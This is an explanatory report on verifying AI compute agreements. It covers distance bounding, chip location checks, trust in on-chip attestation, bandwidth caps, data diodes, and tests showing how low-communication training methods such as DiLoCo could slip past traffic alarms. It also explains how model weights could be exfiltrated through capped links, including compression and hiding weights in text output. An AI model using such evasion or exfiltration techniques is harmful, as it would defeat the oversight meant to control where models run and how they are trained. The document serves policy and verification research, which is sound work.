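Even with protected keys, route evidence can't show that no copy of a packet went elsewhere. Suppose a splitter behind an approved switch sends half the light to the sister site and half to a third building. The splitter doesn't change the packet's contents, so the packet reaches the sister site with every code intact, and no calculation on it can reveal the copy.

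Encryption between attested endpoints would make that copy unreadable, as it would with inline network cards, but a prover that later extracted a key might be able to decrypt the copy. The encryption and the route evidence do not help with condition 3, because both end at the declared endpoint.

### Using response time to limit distance

A verifier can detect some relayed answers by measuring how long they take. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a challenge and its answer take time t for the round trip, the distance d to the machine that answered satisfies

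d ≤ vt/2

where v is the speed of the signal. A round trip of 1 millisecond therefore puts the machine within 100 kilometres, because the signal had to cover the distance twice. Radio signals and light in some special fibres travel at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a verifier that can't rule them out should allow for 150 kilometres.

The time a device takes to compute its answer loosens the distance limit. If signing takes 100 milliseconds, the same formula allows a distance of 10,000 kilometres, which is too loose a limit to be useful. The verifier could subtract the usual signing time, but a prover with a faster device could then answer from beyond the calculated limit.

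In 1993 the cryptographers Stefan Brands and David Chaum published a way around this problem. The device first commits to a series of secret random bits. The verifier then sends its own random bits one at a time, and the device immediately answers each with a simple combination of that bit and one of its secret bits. Only these quick answers count towards the time limit, and the device signs a record of the exchange afterwards. A nearby impostor who had to guess the answers in advance would have about a one in a million chance of getting 20 in a row right.

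That protection depends on the device keeping its bits secret. An owner who could extract them in time could give them to a nearby accomplice to answer with, and still have the distant device sign the record. Distance bounding therefore needs protected hardware, as ordinary attestation does.

Light in fibre needs at least 0.4 milliseconds for the round trip to the sister site 40 kilometres away. A measured time of 0.45 milliseconds would rule out a relay to another country, but the answer could still have come from anywhere within 45 kilometres, including a third building two streets from the sister site. The measurement sets only a maximum distance because the prover can always add a delay, so the answer could even have come from the room next to the cluster.

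Several measuring stations, or *landmarks*, can narrow the area. If two landmarks 150 kilometres apart each measure a 1-millisecond round trip, the device must be in the overlap of two circles with a radius of 100 kilometres. The overlap is 50 kilometres wide and about 130 kilometres long. This can establish which country the device is in, unless the overlap crosses a border, but it is much too coarse to identify a building.

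### Checking where exported chips are

O'Gara and colleagues describe a location check for exported AI chips in which servers in known places would send challenges over the internet, and each chip would sign its answers with its own private key. The delay before each answer would give only a rough measure of the chip's distance, because ordinary internet traffic rarely takes a direct route and congestion adds delay. Some methods convert delay into distance with a fixed ratio, while others use past measurements to estimate the chip's most likely location.

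These conversions give tighter estimates than the physical limit but are easier to fool. At an assumed speed of 100 kilometres per millisecond for internet traffic, a round trip of 4 milliseconds suggests that a chip is 200 kilometres from the landmark, but a chip with a direct private fibre could be 400 kilometres away. O'Gara and colleagues recommend using many landmarks and repeating the measurements, which would make a false location harder to maintain. They also mention a method that remains reliable even if a certain share of the landmarks is compromised.

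Slow answers are less dangerous, because a regulator can treat a chip as being in a forbidden place unless the measurements rule that out. This policy would penalise some honest owners with poor connections. It could also cause problems for a highly secure data centre with no internet access, because opening a connection for location checks would create another exit for the verifier to monitor. O'Gara and colleagues list compatibility with isolated networks among the unsolved questions.

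Chip location has attracted more political interest than proof of network endpoints. US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill required location verification for export-controlled AI chips within 180 days of enactment. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that estimated a chip's location partly from its response times to Nvidia's servers. Optional software would help honest buyers demonstrate compliance, but a smuggler could choose not to install it.

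### The dispute over trusting the chip

Every method so far relies on a chip that keeps its key secret and signs only true statements. Researchers disagree about whether two parties that distrust each other could ever share such a chip.

Supporters of on-chip mechanisms point to features that manufacturers already include. According to O'Gara and colleagues, some checks might require only new firmware or drivers, using existing functions such as secure boot, which refuses to start unapproved software. Baker and colleagues note that some versions of such features are already common because they improve cybersecurity. They think on-chip verification could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, since no other method monitors a chip's work so closely. It could also run automatically on hundreds of thousands of chips, too many for human inspectors to examine individually.

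*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how governments could first require highly secure chips for certain domestic uses, and then use them to verify international rules if major powers decide to coordinate. To prevent secret data centres, it envisages monitoring all relevant chip factories and keeping an international register of powerful AI chips. The register could also supply the device identities that attestation needs, but existing chips come from factories that no international body has supervised.

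Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that the field should give very low priority to processors that two rival states can both trust. Attestation normally depends on the vendor and its supply chain, and rival governments are unlikely to believe that a commercial vendor could protect its products from foreign intelligence services or its own government.

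Cankaya gives the example of a *hardware Trojan* (a malicious change to a chip's circuits) that alters only the distribution of impurities in the silicon. It adds no components and leaves the layout unchanged, so it is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. When Becker, Regazzoni, Paar and Burleson published the original research (abstract in Firmware Security's *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans*, 2018), they stated that no one had yet reported a hardware Trojan in practice. Their work therefore shows that the attack is feasible, not that it is common. But rival states would have far more reason than most attackers to attempt it, and a successful attack might never be reported.

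Cankaya also cites three decades of attempts to build mutually trusted electronics for nuclear inspections, which in his account succeeded only with extremely simple chips. An AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, and testing that it performs its intended functions doesn't show that it does nothing else. The nuclear work is a strong precedent because the researchers had a much smaller device to check and faced a similar level of distrust.

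*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys threats from design through manufacturing and agrees that no single countermeasure is sufficient. Cankaya and colleagues cite the survey as a reason to avoid mutually trusted processors altogether. Ilhan and colleagues are more hopeful and propose several layers of protection, with the strictest checks for the most critical chips and neutral authorities to carry them out. They want the results to be usable even between geopolitical competitors.

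The remaining disagreement is partly about how much assurance is enough. Ansari argues that governance hardware should make tampering evident, as nuclear safeguards do, because preventing it entirely is unrealistic. That standard suits a covert adversary who fears exposure. However, a seal that shows when a case has been opened would not reveal a flaw that was in the chip when it left the factory. Cankaya adds that a state could secretly test its attacks on copies of the equipment and use only those that worked reliably, which would reduce its risk of being caught.

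Ansari reports an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another 4 years for their use to become widespread enough. Attestation using existing features could start sooner, but Baker and colleagues warn that insecure chips already in service might have to be replaced.

The case for on-chip mechanisms is strongest when the verifier trusts the manufacturer and the prover has limited means to attack the hardware. An exporting government checking a buyer's chips may be in this position, particularly if its own companies designed them. A developer may also be in this position if it rents chips from a cloud company and wants to know that the company can't copy its model. A national regulator could also rely on attestation from domestic operators, who would risk their licences by tampering. In each case the prover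 must still trust that the chip won't leak its secrets, but it has usually accepted that risk by buying the chip.

Cankaya's objection is persuasive in the case of the United States and China. An American verifier might believe a signature from an American chip in a Chinese data centre, but the Chinese operator could reasonably fear that the chip also revealed the operator's data. A Chinese chip would reassure the operator but not the verifier. A third country's chip would help only if both sides trusted its factories and believed that the other had not infiltrated them. Attestation could still make cheating harder between such states, but their agreement would also need evidence that did not depend on a chip both sides trusted.

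## Links built to carry little data

If a link can carry only a small amount of data, connecting it to an undeclared endpoint is of little use. A *narrow channel* is a link whose capacity is capped, ideally by its physical parts. Inspectors can examine and test a slow cable themselves, so this approach could suit states that can't agree on a chip to trust.

A cap limits how much data crosses a link but does not identify where it goes. It helps with condition 4, that some limit applies to what crosses, and it reduces the harm if condition 2 or 3 fails. How much harm remains depends on what the undeclared party is trying to do. A cap can make it impractical to train a model jointly over the link, because that requires enormous transfers. Renting out the chips to a forbidden customer requires very little data, because the customer only sends questions and receives text, so any cap that allows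 an honest text service also allows a secret one. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, 128 Nvidia H100 chips writing text with a large language model produce about 17 kilobytes per second, roughly the data rate of two digital phone calls.

### How much more data training needs

Language models read and write text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. During *inference*, which means running a trained model, a pod receives tokens and sends tokens back. It doesn't need to communicate with other pods running the same model.

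Training, by contrast, most commonly uses *data parallelism*, in which each group of chips holds a copy of the model and learns from its own share of the training data. After each step, the groups exchange gradients, one for every parameter, and average them to keep the copies identical.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per gradient, each step produces

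671 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes = 1.342 terabytes (TB)

Each group sends its own gradients and receives the averages. If a step takes 10 seconds, the traffic is

2 × 1.342 TB ÷ 10 s ≈ 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second

For inference, they consider a pod of 72 chips, each processing 10,000 tokens per second at two bytes per token:

72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes per second

Training therefore needs to send almost 190,000 times as much data across the pod's boundary as inference does. The training figure assumes that the groups exchange every gradient at every step without compression. The inference figure assumes text only and omits network protocol overhead. It also allows two bytes per token, which requires slight compression for some models, because two bytes can distinguish only 65,536 tokens and some vocabularies are twice that size. The assumed rate of 10,000 tokens per second is near the top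 of the range for current hardware, so a typical pod would need less. Sarbakysh and Moskvin present these numbers as rough estimates, but the gap is so wide that large errors would not close it. If a cheater reduced training traffic a thousandfold, it would still be almost 190 times the inference traffic.

### Fast inside a pod, slow outside it

In 2024 Kulp and colleagues proposed the *Fixed Set*, a small group of chips with very fast connections to each other and very limited communication with anything else. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which Kulp co-wrote, describes how the chips could enforce this limit themselves. Each chip would exchange data only with the others in its pod. A protected part of the hardware would check for altered firmware or additional chips and disable the pod if it found either.

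The owner might get around this by sending data through the connection between a chip and its server's main processor. That would probably slow training, and designers could add a delay to slow it further. Broken chips are also common in large clusters, and it is still unclear how an owner could replace one securely if the pod accepts only its original members.

Scher and Thiergart moved the limit from the chips to the networking equipment, so that it could apply to chips already in use. A pod should be large enough for efficient inference but not much larger, because the cap does nothing about training inside it. Their example of 128 chips matches the group size used for most of the training of Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters. They then compared what such a pod would need to send or receive for different purposes:

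| Use of the link | Bytes per second in each direction |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 billion |
| Training with 10,000 times less communication | 13.1 million |
| Proposed cap (1 megabit per second) | 125,000 |
| Inference at full speed | 85,000 |

In the second row, Scher and Thiergart allow for a determined cheater who makes each data exchange 100 times smaller and exchanges data 100 times less often. The cap would still slow this run by a factor of about 100, so 90 days of training would take nearly 25 years. They call the numbers illustrative. They multiplied savings from separate experiments, though the combined savings might not equal the product, and scaled up the inference figure from a test on 16 chips.

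A cheater could also divide the model by layers instead of copying it. Each pod would hold a few layers and pass its intermediate results to the next pod, which is called *pipeline parallelism*. In Scher and Thiergart's example, the intermediate result for one token consists of 5,000 numbers of 16 bits each. A link of 1 megabit per second could carry the results for only 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression, while Llama's training processed about 2.6 million tokens per second.

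Reinforcement learning is harder to restrict, because a model learns from graded attempts at tasks and most of the computing goes into producing those attempts, which is inference and so permitted under the cap. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a post on inference verification, describes a developer that generates attempts on its declared pods and calculates the updates in secret data centres with about 5 per cent of its chips. The developer would have to send each new version of the model back to the pods. At 100 kilobytes per second, a 3-gigabyte section of a model would arrive in about eight hours, a delay the post describes as tolerable. A cap that made large pre-training runs impractical could therefore have little effect on reinforcement learning.

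### What enforces the cap

The simplest way to impose a limit would be to unplug the fast cables. The same post suggests disconnecting the cables that carry about 400 gigabytes per second between server racks and replacing them with copper connections of perhaps 100 megabytes per second. A technician with a spare cable could undo this in minutes, but cameras would show someone reconnecting the racks, and seals over the empty ports would show whether anyone had opened them between inspections. In a network with optical circuit switches, inspectors would have to unplug the fibres at the racks, because software can change the connections between any fibres still plugged into the switches. Even the copper link would have more than seven times the capacity that Scher and Thiergart's determined cheater would need.

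A slow *transceiver*, the module that converts electrical signals into light and back, could lower the limit further. Software can't make it run faster than its components allow, but many transceivers are easy to swap, so the prover could install a faster one within seconds. An inspector would check serial numbers and seals, then try to send data above the limit. Because this test could miss a module with a hidden fast mode, Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring the supply chain. Inspectors could also remove randomly chosen modules for laboratory tests. Standard Ethernet cables would be too fast, since they usually carry at least 1 gigabit per second.

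Scher and Thiergart's main proposal is a limiter installed on the link, with a physical switch that selects either 1 megabit or 400 gigabits per second. A camera can record the switch's position without revealing anything about the data. But the camera would not show whether the prover had disabled the switch by altering the electronics, so inspectors would also need seals and test traffic to detect that.

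*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from the company Lucid Computing, suggests placing two limiters in series, one built by each side. The slower one sets the speed, so neither side has to trust the other's device to enforce the cap. Pairing devices from rival countries would work less well for attestation chips, which have a much harder job. A limiter only counts bytes, and the prover can encrypt the data before it reaches the limiter. The verifier would still have to protect its own device from tampering inside the prover's building.

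Software throttles take little work to install but are easy to defeat. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype, a program on each server counts the data it sends and receives, and the system raises an alert if the total crosses a threshold. They estimate that simple monitors and limiters would take a couple of person-weeks to install. They call their version trivially spoofable, because an administrator on the prover's side could raise the limit or submit false counts. An inspector would need an independent counter on the cable or trustworthy attestation of the software to detect this. They suggest that companies could start with voluntary software monitoring and add outside verification later.

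A *data diode* reduces the capacity in one direction to zero. In a typical optical diode, the sending side has a light source but no detector, and the receiving side has a detector but no light source, so no software change can make data travel backwards. The prover would have to replace the diode or add a separate return path. An inspector could open the diode, check its parts and seal it, but would still have to search for other cables.

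RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes diodes and strict internal partitions to protect models from the most capable state attackers. According to RAND, such a facility could be built with existing technology, but its limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make it unsuitable for general use. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Srinivasan and Vasu, who have filed a provisional patent application, describe a more isolated system in *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (2026). Their terminal runs a model locally, receives data by broadcast or through a diode, and cannot send anything back to an external network.

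A remote chatbot can't work over a single one-way diode, because questions have to come in and answers have to go out. An operator could install two diodes facing in opposite directions, which would restore two-way communication but let the parties set and inspect a separate limit for each direction. A diode alone doesn't limit how much data flows in the direction it allows.

### Sending requests to random pods

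Lucid Computing combines a looser cap with restrictions on memory and routing. The company is developing a proof of concept and has a commercial interest in the approach. Its design has three main parts:

- **Small pods.** Each pod is just large enough to run the biggest permitted model. Lucid's example is a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running a model with 6 trillion parameters, its estimate for a current leading model.
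- **A traffic shaper.** A device at the pod's boundary limits traffic to 1 gigabit per second in each direction, averaged over a minute.
- **A random router.** Every request goes to a randomly chosen pod. Pods cannot contact each other directly or receive requests by any other route.

The design is meant to stop anyone from training models much larger than the one the pods are built to run. Training takes more memory than inference because the chips also have to store gradients and other working data. By Lucid's estimate, training a model with 60 trillion parameters would take at least 480 TB, while each pod has 30.5 TB of usable memory. A cheater would have to split the model into 16 stages, each in a different pod, and pass intermediate results between them. Only about one pod in 16 would hold the right stage for any given result, so with random routing the cheater would have to send each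 result about 16 times on average before it reached a useful pod.

Lucid estimates the slowdown *I* with the formula

I ≥ τ × 2(S − 1) × b / (f × β)

Here τ is the number of tokens a pod could process per second without the restrictions (12,000), and S is the number of stages (16). The intermediate result for one token takes b bytes (about 33,000), f is the fraction of pods that can use it (1/16), and β is the cap (125 million bytes per second). The factor 2(S − 1) appears because each token's results cross the 15 boundaries between stages once in each direction.

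These values give a slowdown of about 1,500. If the cheater could compress the results to a quarter of their size, the slowdown would fall to about 370. Lucid gives 350 as a conservative minimum. At a slowdown of 370, a run that would normally take 440 pods three months would take 10,000 pods about four years.

Lucid had Anthropic's Claude produce the analysis behind these estimates, and says it has not yet built or attacked the design. The arithmetic is sound, and several assumptions favour the cheater, such as perfect overlap between computing and communication. But the result depends on guesses about models that don't exist yet. The slowdown also scales inversely with the cap, so a limit of 10 gigabits per second would reduce it to a factor of about 37.

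Lucid identifies control over the routers as the most important remaining risk. If the prover could decide which pods shared a router, it could group all the pods holding the same stage, and random routing would no longer matter. The slowdown would drop to between 90 and 220, or as low as 25 with compression. Lucid therefore recommends that auditors assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly. To rebuild the groups after a reshuffle, a cheater would need 30 to 70 hours to move each pod's training data through the capped link.

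The design offers much less protection against training smaller models. Lucid's cap is 1,000 times higher than Scher and Thiergart's, largely because it leaves room for images. The determined cheater in Scher and Thiergart's analysis, who trains a copy of Llama in each pod, would need only about a tenth of Lucid's cap. Random routing would also be less of an obstacle, because every pod could use the same averaged gradients. Lucid makes no claim about training within a single pod, but says the restrictions would prevent such runs from using several pods efficiently. That seems doubtful if Scher and Thiergart's estimates are right. Newer chips would need to exchange data more often, which would use up some of the margin, but perhaps not all.

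Honest developers would have to adapt their services as well. A pod could no longer search the web or run code for an AI agent. Software outside the pod would have to do these tasks and return the result as a new request. Since that request might reach a different pod, it would also have to include the whole conversation so far. Lucid expects modest changes for ordinary text services but much more disruption for debugging, fine-tuning and research.

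### Loading models through a narrow channel

If a link is capped at 1 megabit per second, loading Llama 3.1 into a pod would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing high speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. At 400 gigabits per second, the same model would load in about 16 seconds, so these high-speed periods need tighter control than ordinary traffic.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending the weights to a server the verifier trusts, which would check them before they entered the cluster. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a list of declared models that could use a fast channel without counting towards the limit. A controlled exception could combine these ideas:

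1. The prover registers a hash of the model file.
2. The prover copies the file to a staging server outside the pod, which computes the hash again.
3. If the hashes match, the server sends the file through a fast, inward-only link. The outward link stays at its usual limit.
4. A counter closes the fast link once the full length of the file has passed.

Reloading the same file would then be fairly safe, because a matching hash shows that nobody has added gradients or a newly trained version. New files are harder to check, because the verifier might not be able to tell a routine product update from the latest stage of a forbidden training run. An agreement could limit how many new versions the prover may load each month, which would allow normal releases but not a run that needed updated weights every few hours.

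The prover would have to trust the staging server with its most valuable file, and the verifier would have to trust the hashes the server computes. Cankaya's objection to shared processors applies here too, though a server that only stores and hashes files can use much simpler hardware than an AI chip.

Images and video could also exceed a strict cap. Scher and Thiergart suggest that many pods could handle only text, or accept images but produce only text, while a smaller number handled larger files under closer supervision. Sarbakysh and Moskvin would let a prover negotiate a higher limit if it showed a need. Nightly backups to a sister site are harder to exempt because their contents change each time, so a registered hash can't show that a new file is really a backup.

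### Slowing the theft of a model

Limits on outgoing data can also protect a model's weights. Scher and Thiergart compare their cap to an idea from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who suggested in 2024 that upload limits could make stealing a model take prohibitively long. The weights are far larger than the text a model normally produces, so a low limit could slow a thief without affecting customers.

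When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced an early version of this, called *egress bandwidth controls*, which limit the flow of data out of a secure environment. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists them among Anthropic's defences against non-state attackers and says that its security systems can block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is removing model weights. Anthropic called the controls preliminary but expected the limits to become low enough that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had broken into much of its network. Anthropic operates these controls to protect itself, so they don't verify anything for outsiders.

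The table shows how long a thief would need to copy a 1 TB model over a link at full capacity. Preliminary research cited by Scher and Thiergart suggests a thief could compress a model to about one bit per parameter and recover some of the lost performance by retraining it. For a model stored at 16 bits per parameter, that would cut the transfer time by a factor of 16.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time for 1 TB | Time after 16-fold compression |
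|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits per second | 20 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 14 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 6 days |

A longer transfer gives the defender more chances to notice. If the chance of detection is one in ten each day, a thief who needs 93 days has about a one in 18,000 chance of escaping detection. Compressing the data so that the transfer takes six days raises that chance to 53 per cent.

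A bandwidth limit that discourages training across pods may be far too loose to prevent theft of model weights. Scher and Thiergart point out that making a transfer take ten hours might be enough to discourage such training, because the exchange must be repeated many times. A thief needs to copy the weights only once, and Lucid's cap of 1 gigabit per second would allow a 6 TB model to be copied out of a single pod in about 13 hours.

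The data rates allowed to individual pods also add up. If 1,000 pods run the same model and each can send 1 megabit per second, a thief who controls them all can take a different part of the model from each and finish in the 2.2 hours shown for 1 gigabit per second. The operator therefore also needs a limit for the whole site, but it must leave room for customers' traffic. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, 1,000 pods of 128 chips would produce about 17 megabytes of text per second. A thief who replaced all of that text with weights could remove 1 TB in 16 hours, though customers would notice immediately. Hiding the weights in 1 per cent of the text would take about 68 days and would be much harder to detect.

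## Tests of capacity limits against real workloads

The estimates behind these caps come mostly from calculations. In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin published measurements of the traffic that training and inference produce on real hardware. Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal to cap traffic between pods, supervised the project. The measurements confirmed a very large gap between training and inference traffic. A simple alarm also detected a training method designed to communicate rarely. But the test used only four chips, and other recent results suggest that the same limit would be less effective against a determined cheater with a large cluster.

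### Four GPUs and one cable

The test cluster had two servers, or *nodes*, in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Each node held two Nvidia A100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory apiece, and a single 100-gigabit Ethernet link joined the nodes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran five basic workloads:

- training Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, for 400 steps across both nodes
- training a 3.7-billion-parameter version of Mixtral, which uses only part of the model for each token
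- answering text questions with Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters
- generating images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels with Stable Diffusion XL
- generating five-second video clips with Wan2.2

A small program on each node read the network counters and sent them to a database every 15 seconds. The charts showed five-minute averages. After comparing the workloads, Sarbakysh and Moskvin set alarm thresholds of 1 megabyte per second (MB/s) and 2 GB in an hour. They also proposed 1 MB/s as a hard limit.

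| Workload | Traffic between the nodes |
|---|---|
| Training, either model | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| Text inference | About 10 kB/s |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 700 kB/s |
| Video generation | Below 1 MB/s, with long gaps between bursts |

Training therefore produced at least 200,000 times as much traffic as text inference. An introductory chart in the same write-up shows training nearer 1 GB/s, which would still be 100,000 times as much. Video needed less capacity than images because the chips took so long to compute each clip.

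Image generation came much closer to the limit. The test generated one image every two seconds, so a peak of 700 kB/s corresponds to about 1.4 MB per image. A node that produced one image per second would exceed the 1 MB/s limit unless the operator compressed the files. Even at the tested speed, an hour of continuous traffic at the peak rate would total 2.5 GB and set off the hourly alarm.

Larger pods would also need a higher limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a 72-chip pod serving text at full speed needs about 1.4 MB/s, which is more than their limit for a two-chip node. Raising the limit would leave more room for hidden training.

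Loading a model caused a brief spike far above the limit. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 2 is 140 GB and would take about 39 hours to load at 1 MB/s. An alarm would need an exception for such transfers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that loading sends data in one direction only, whereas training has to send updates both ways, so a large outward transfer shouldn't qualify for the exception.

### Training that synchronises rarely

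Ordinary data-parallel training exchanges gradients after every step. *DiLoCo*, short for distributed low-communication training, lets each site work alone for many steps before it contacts the others. Douillard and colleagues introduced it in 2023. One round works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ.
2. Site r trains its own copy for H steps on its own share of the data and ends with parameters θᵣ.
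3. The site computes the difference Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ, called a *pseudo-gradient* because the sites use it in place of a gradient.
4. The sites average their pseudo-gradients and update the shared model.

In the simplest version, with R sites, the update is

θ_new = θ − (α/R)(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_R)

where α controls the size of the update. If α is 1, the new model is just the average of the sites' models. The sites exchange data once every H steps, so a larger H means less traffic. It also gives the copies more time to drift apart, which can make the average less useful.

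To simulate a cheater, Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model again using DiLoCo, with each node working alone for 500 steps between exchanges. Total traffic between the nodes fell from over 10 terabytes (TB) to about 100 GB. The traffic changed from a steady 2 GB/s to bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s separated by long gaps. Those bursts were still at least 150 times the alarm threshold, so they triggered the alarm.

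### What an alarm catches and what a cap prevents

DiLoCo triggered the alarm because the nodes sent each update as fast as the link allowed. A more careful cheater could spread the same data over a longer period. *Streaming DiLoCo*, published in 2025, already does something similar by synchronising one part of the model at a time while the chips continue training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test this method.

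The monitor's rate alarm also responded only if traffic was above 1 MB/s at the end of a 15-second sampling period, so a cheater could avoid it by timing short bursts between samples. The hourly total would limit such bursts to 2 GB per hour, so sending 100 GB would take 50 hours. An alarm also depends on someone responding to it, and the training can continue until they do.

A hard cap works without precise sampling or a quick response because it slows the data itself. At 1 MB/s, the 10 TB from the ordinary training run would take about 116 days to cross the link, compared with less than an hour and a half at the measured 2 GB/s. The 100 GB from the DiLoCo run would take about 28 hours under the cap, which would delay that run but wouldn't make it impractical.

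The delay grows with the size of the model. For a model with 671 billion parameters, one uncompressed exchange at two bytes per parameter is 1.342 TB, which takes about 15.5 days at 1 MB/s. If the cheater can compress it a hundredfold, it takes about 3.7 hours. Whether that delay matters depends on how much training the site can do in the meantime. If it can compute and send data at the same time, the slowdown is roughly

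slowdown ≈ D / (c × β × H × t)

Here D is the size of the uncompressed exchange, c the compression factor, β the cap, H the number of steps between exchanges and t the time per step. With t = 10 seconds and a cap of 1 MB/s, the results are:

| Compression | Steps between exchanges | Time to send one exchange | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 15.5 days | 134,000 times |
| 100-fold | 1 | 3.7 hours | 1,300 times |
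| 100-fold | 30 | 3.7 hours | 45 times |
| 100-fold | 500 | 3.7 hours | 2.7 times |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin write that a reasonable limit would slow training by a prohibitive factor, such as 100. Their limit easily does that for ordinary training, but not for the combination in the last row. Scher and Thiergart's cap of 1 megabit per second, one-eighth of that limit, would raise the last figure to about 21. The calculation ignores any loss of learning from compression and infrequent exchanges, so the real penalty would be higher, by an amount that depends on how well such methods work at scale.

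### The largest low-communication runs

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 72 billion parameters that participants trained over ordinary internet connections, using about 1.1 trillion tokens of data. The project expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs and rewarded them for the computing power they contributed. Anyone could join or leave during training, and a scoring system selected which contributions to include. Shutting down one site wouldn't stop a hidden training run that worked the same way.

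Participants exchanged updates every 30 steps using SparseLoCo, which divided most of each pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block. Each number sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position. A block therefore shrank from 131,072 bits to 896, a compression factor of 146. The sender kept what it had left out and added it to the next update, so the information was delayed rather than lost.

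The 146-fold saving is measured against sending four bytes per number. Against the two-byte exchange in the scaling example, the saving is 73-fold, somewhat less than the hundredfold assumed there. One participant's update for the 72-billion-parameter model would be about 2 GB and take 33 minutes to send at 1 MB/s.

Receiving updates would take longer, because each participant downloaded every selected contribution. With 20 participants, the other 19 updates would total about 37 GB and take more than 10 hours to download. A cheater could avoid this by averaging the updates on a machine outside the capped pods and compressing the average again. Limits on incoming data therefore matter as much as limits on outgoing data, at least while the cheater has no such machine.

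The finished model performed about as well as two older models of similar size trained in conventional data centres. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 67.1 per cent, compared with 65.6 for Llama 2 and 65.5 for LLM360 K2. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6 per cent, below Llama 2's 84.3 and K2's 82.9. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled, because the models used different data and training recipes. Nobody trained the same model over ordinary fast links to measure how much the slow ones had reduced its performance.

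The run was also still much smaller than those used to train the largest models. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, it took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, an eightieth of the computing used for the largest Llama 3.1 model. But progress has been fast. INTELLECT-1, an earlier model trained over the internet, had 10 billion parameters and scored 32.7 per cent on MMLU.

Participants in Covenant-72B uploaded their updates to Cloudflare, a commercial storage service, and downloaded each other's updates from it instead of connecting directly. In a hidden run organised this way, every link would end at the storage service. A prover could truthfully declare the service as an endpoint and call the traffic backups, while other sites collected the data. Condition 3, that the endpoint passes nothing on to undeclared parties, would be false even though conditions 1 and 2 were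 true.

These methods still use much more capacity than the proposed cap of 1 MB/s allows. In a test described in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), 20 participants synchronised a 70-billion-parameter model in about 70 seconds on average. The test machine received up to 500 megabits per second and sent up to 110, about 60 and 14 times the cap.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) gives the capacity needed to train a much smaller model, with 5 billion parameters, across two data centres. If a step takes five seconds, ordinary data-parallel training needs 37 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy 90 per cent of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo needs 0.59, or 0.15 if it sends four-bit numbers. Keeping the chips busy only half the time still takes 0.05 gigabits per second, about six times the 1 MB/s cap. A cheater could need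 less capacity by exchanging updates less often, but the model would learn somewhat less well.

Ansari quotes a warning from Ramiah and colleagues that networking restrictions are "increasingly questionable" because large-scale training can now be done with a hundredth of the bandwidth. A hundredfold saving alone would not defeat a cap, since ordinary training needs almost 190,000 times the capacity of text inference. Combined savings are a greater concern because they multiply. Compressing each exchange a hundredfold and making exchanges 500 times less often would reduce traffic 50,000-fold, if the model still learned properly.

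### Small sites and compute thresholds

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, used a simulator to estimate how much training a developer could do at many small sites. Each simulated site has at most the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the level above which a 2025 proposal for an international agreement would require registration. The sites have ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits per second with a 100-millisecond delay, and the developer has up to two years.

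The simulator multiplies the number of computing operations by an efficiency factor:

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

The four terms cover infrequent synchronisation, compressed updates, differences between the copies, and compression of intermediate results when several sites share one copy of the model. Rahman took the values from published experiments and extrapolated them to larger models. Small sites also have limited memory, which can force the developer to train a small model for longer than is efficient. The last column below adds a penalty for this.

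| Training computation reached (operations) | Number of sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent in an efficient conventional run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (largest Llama 3.1) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

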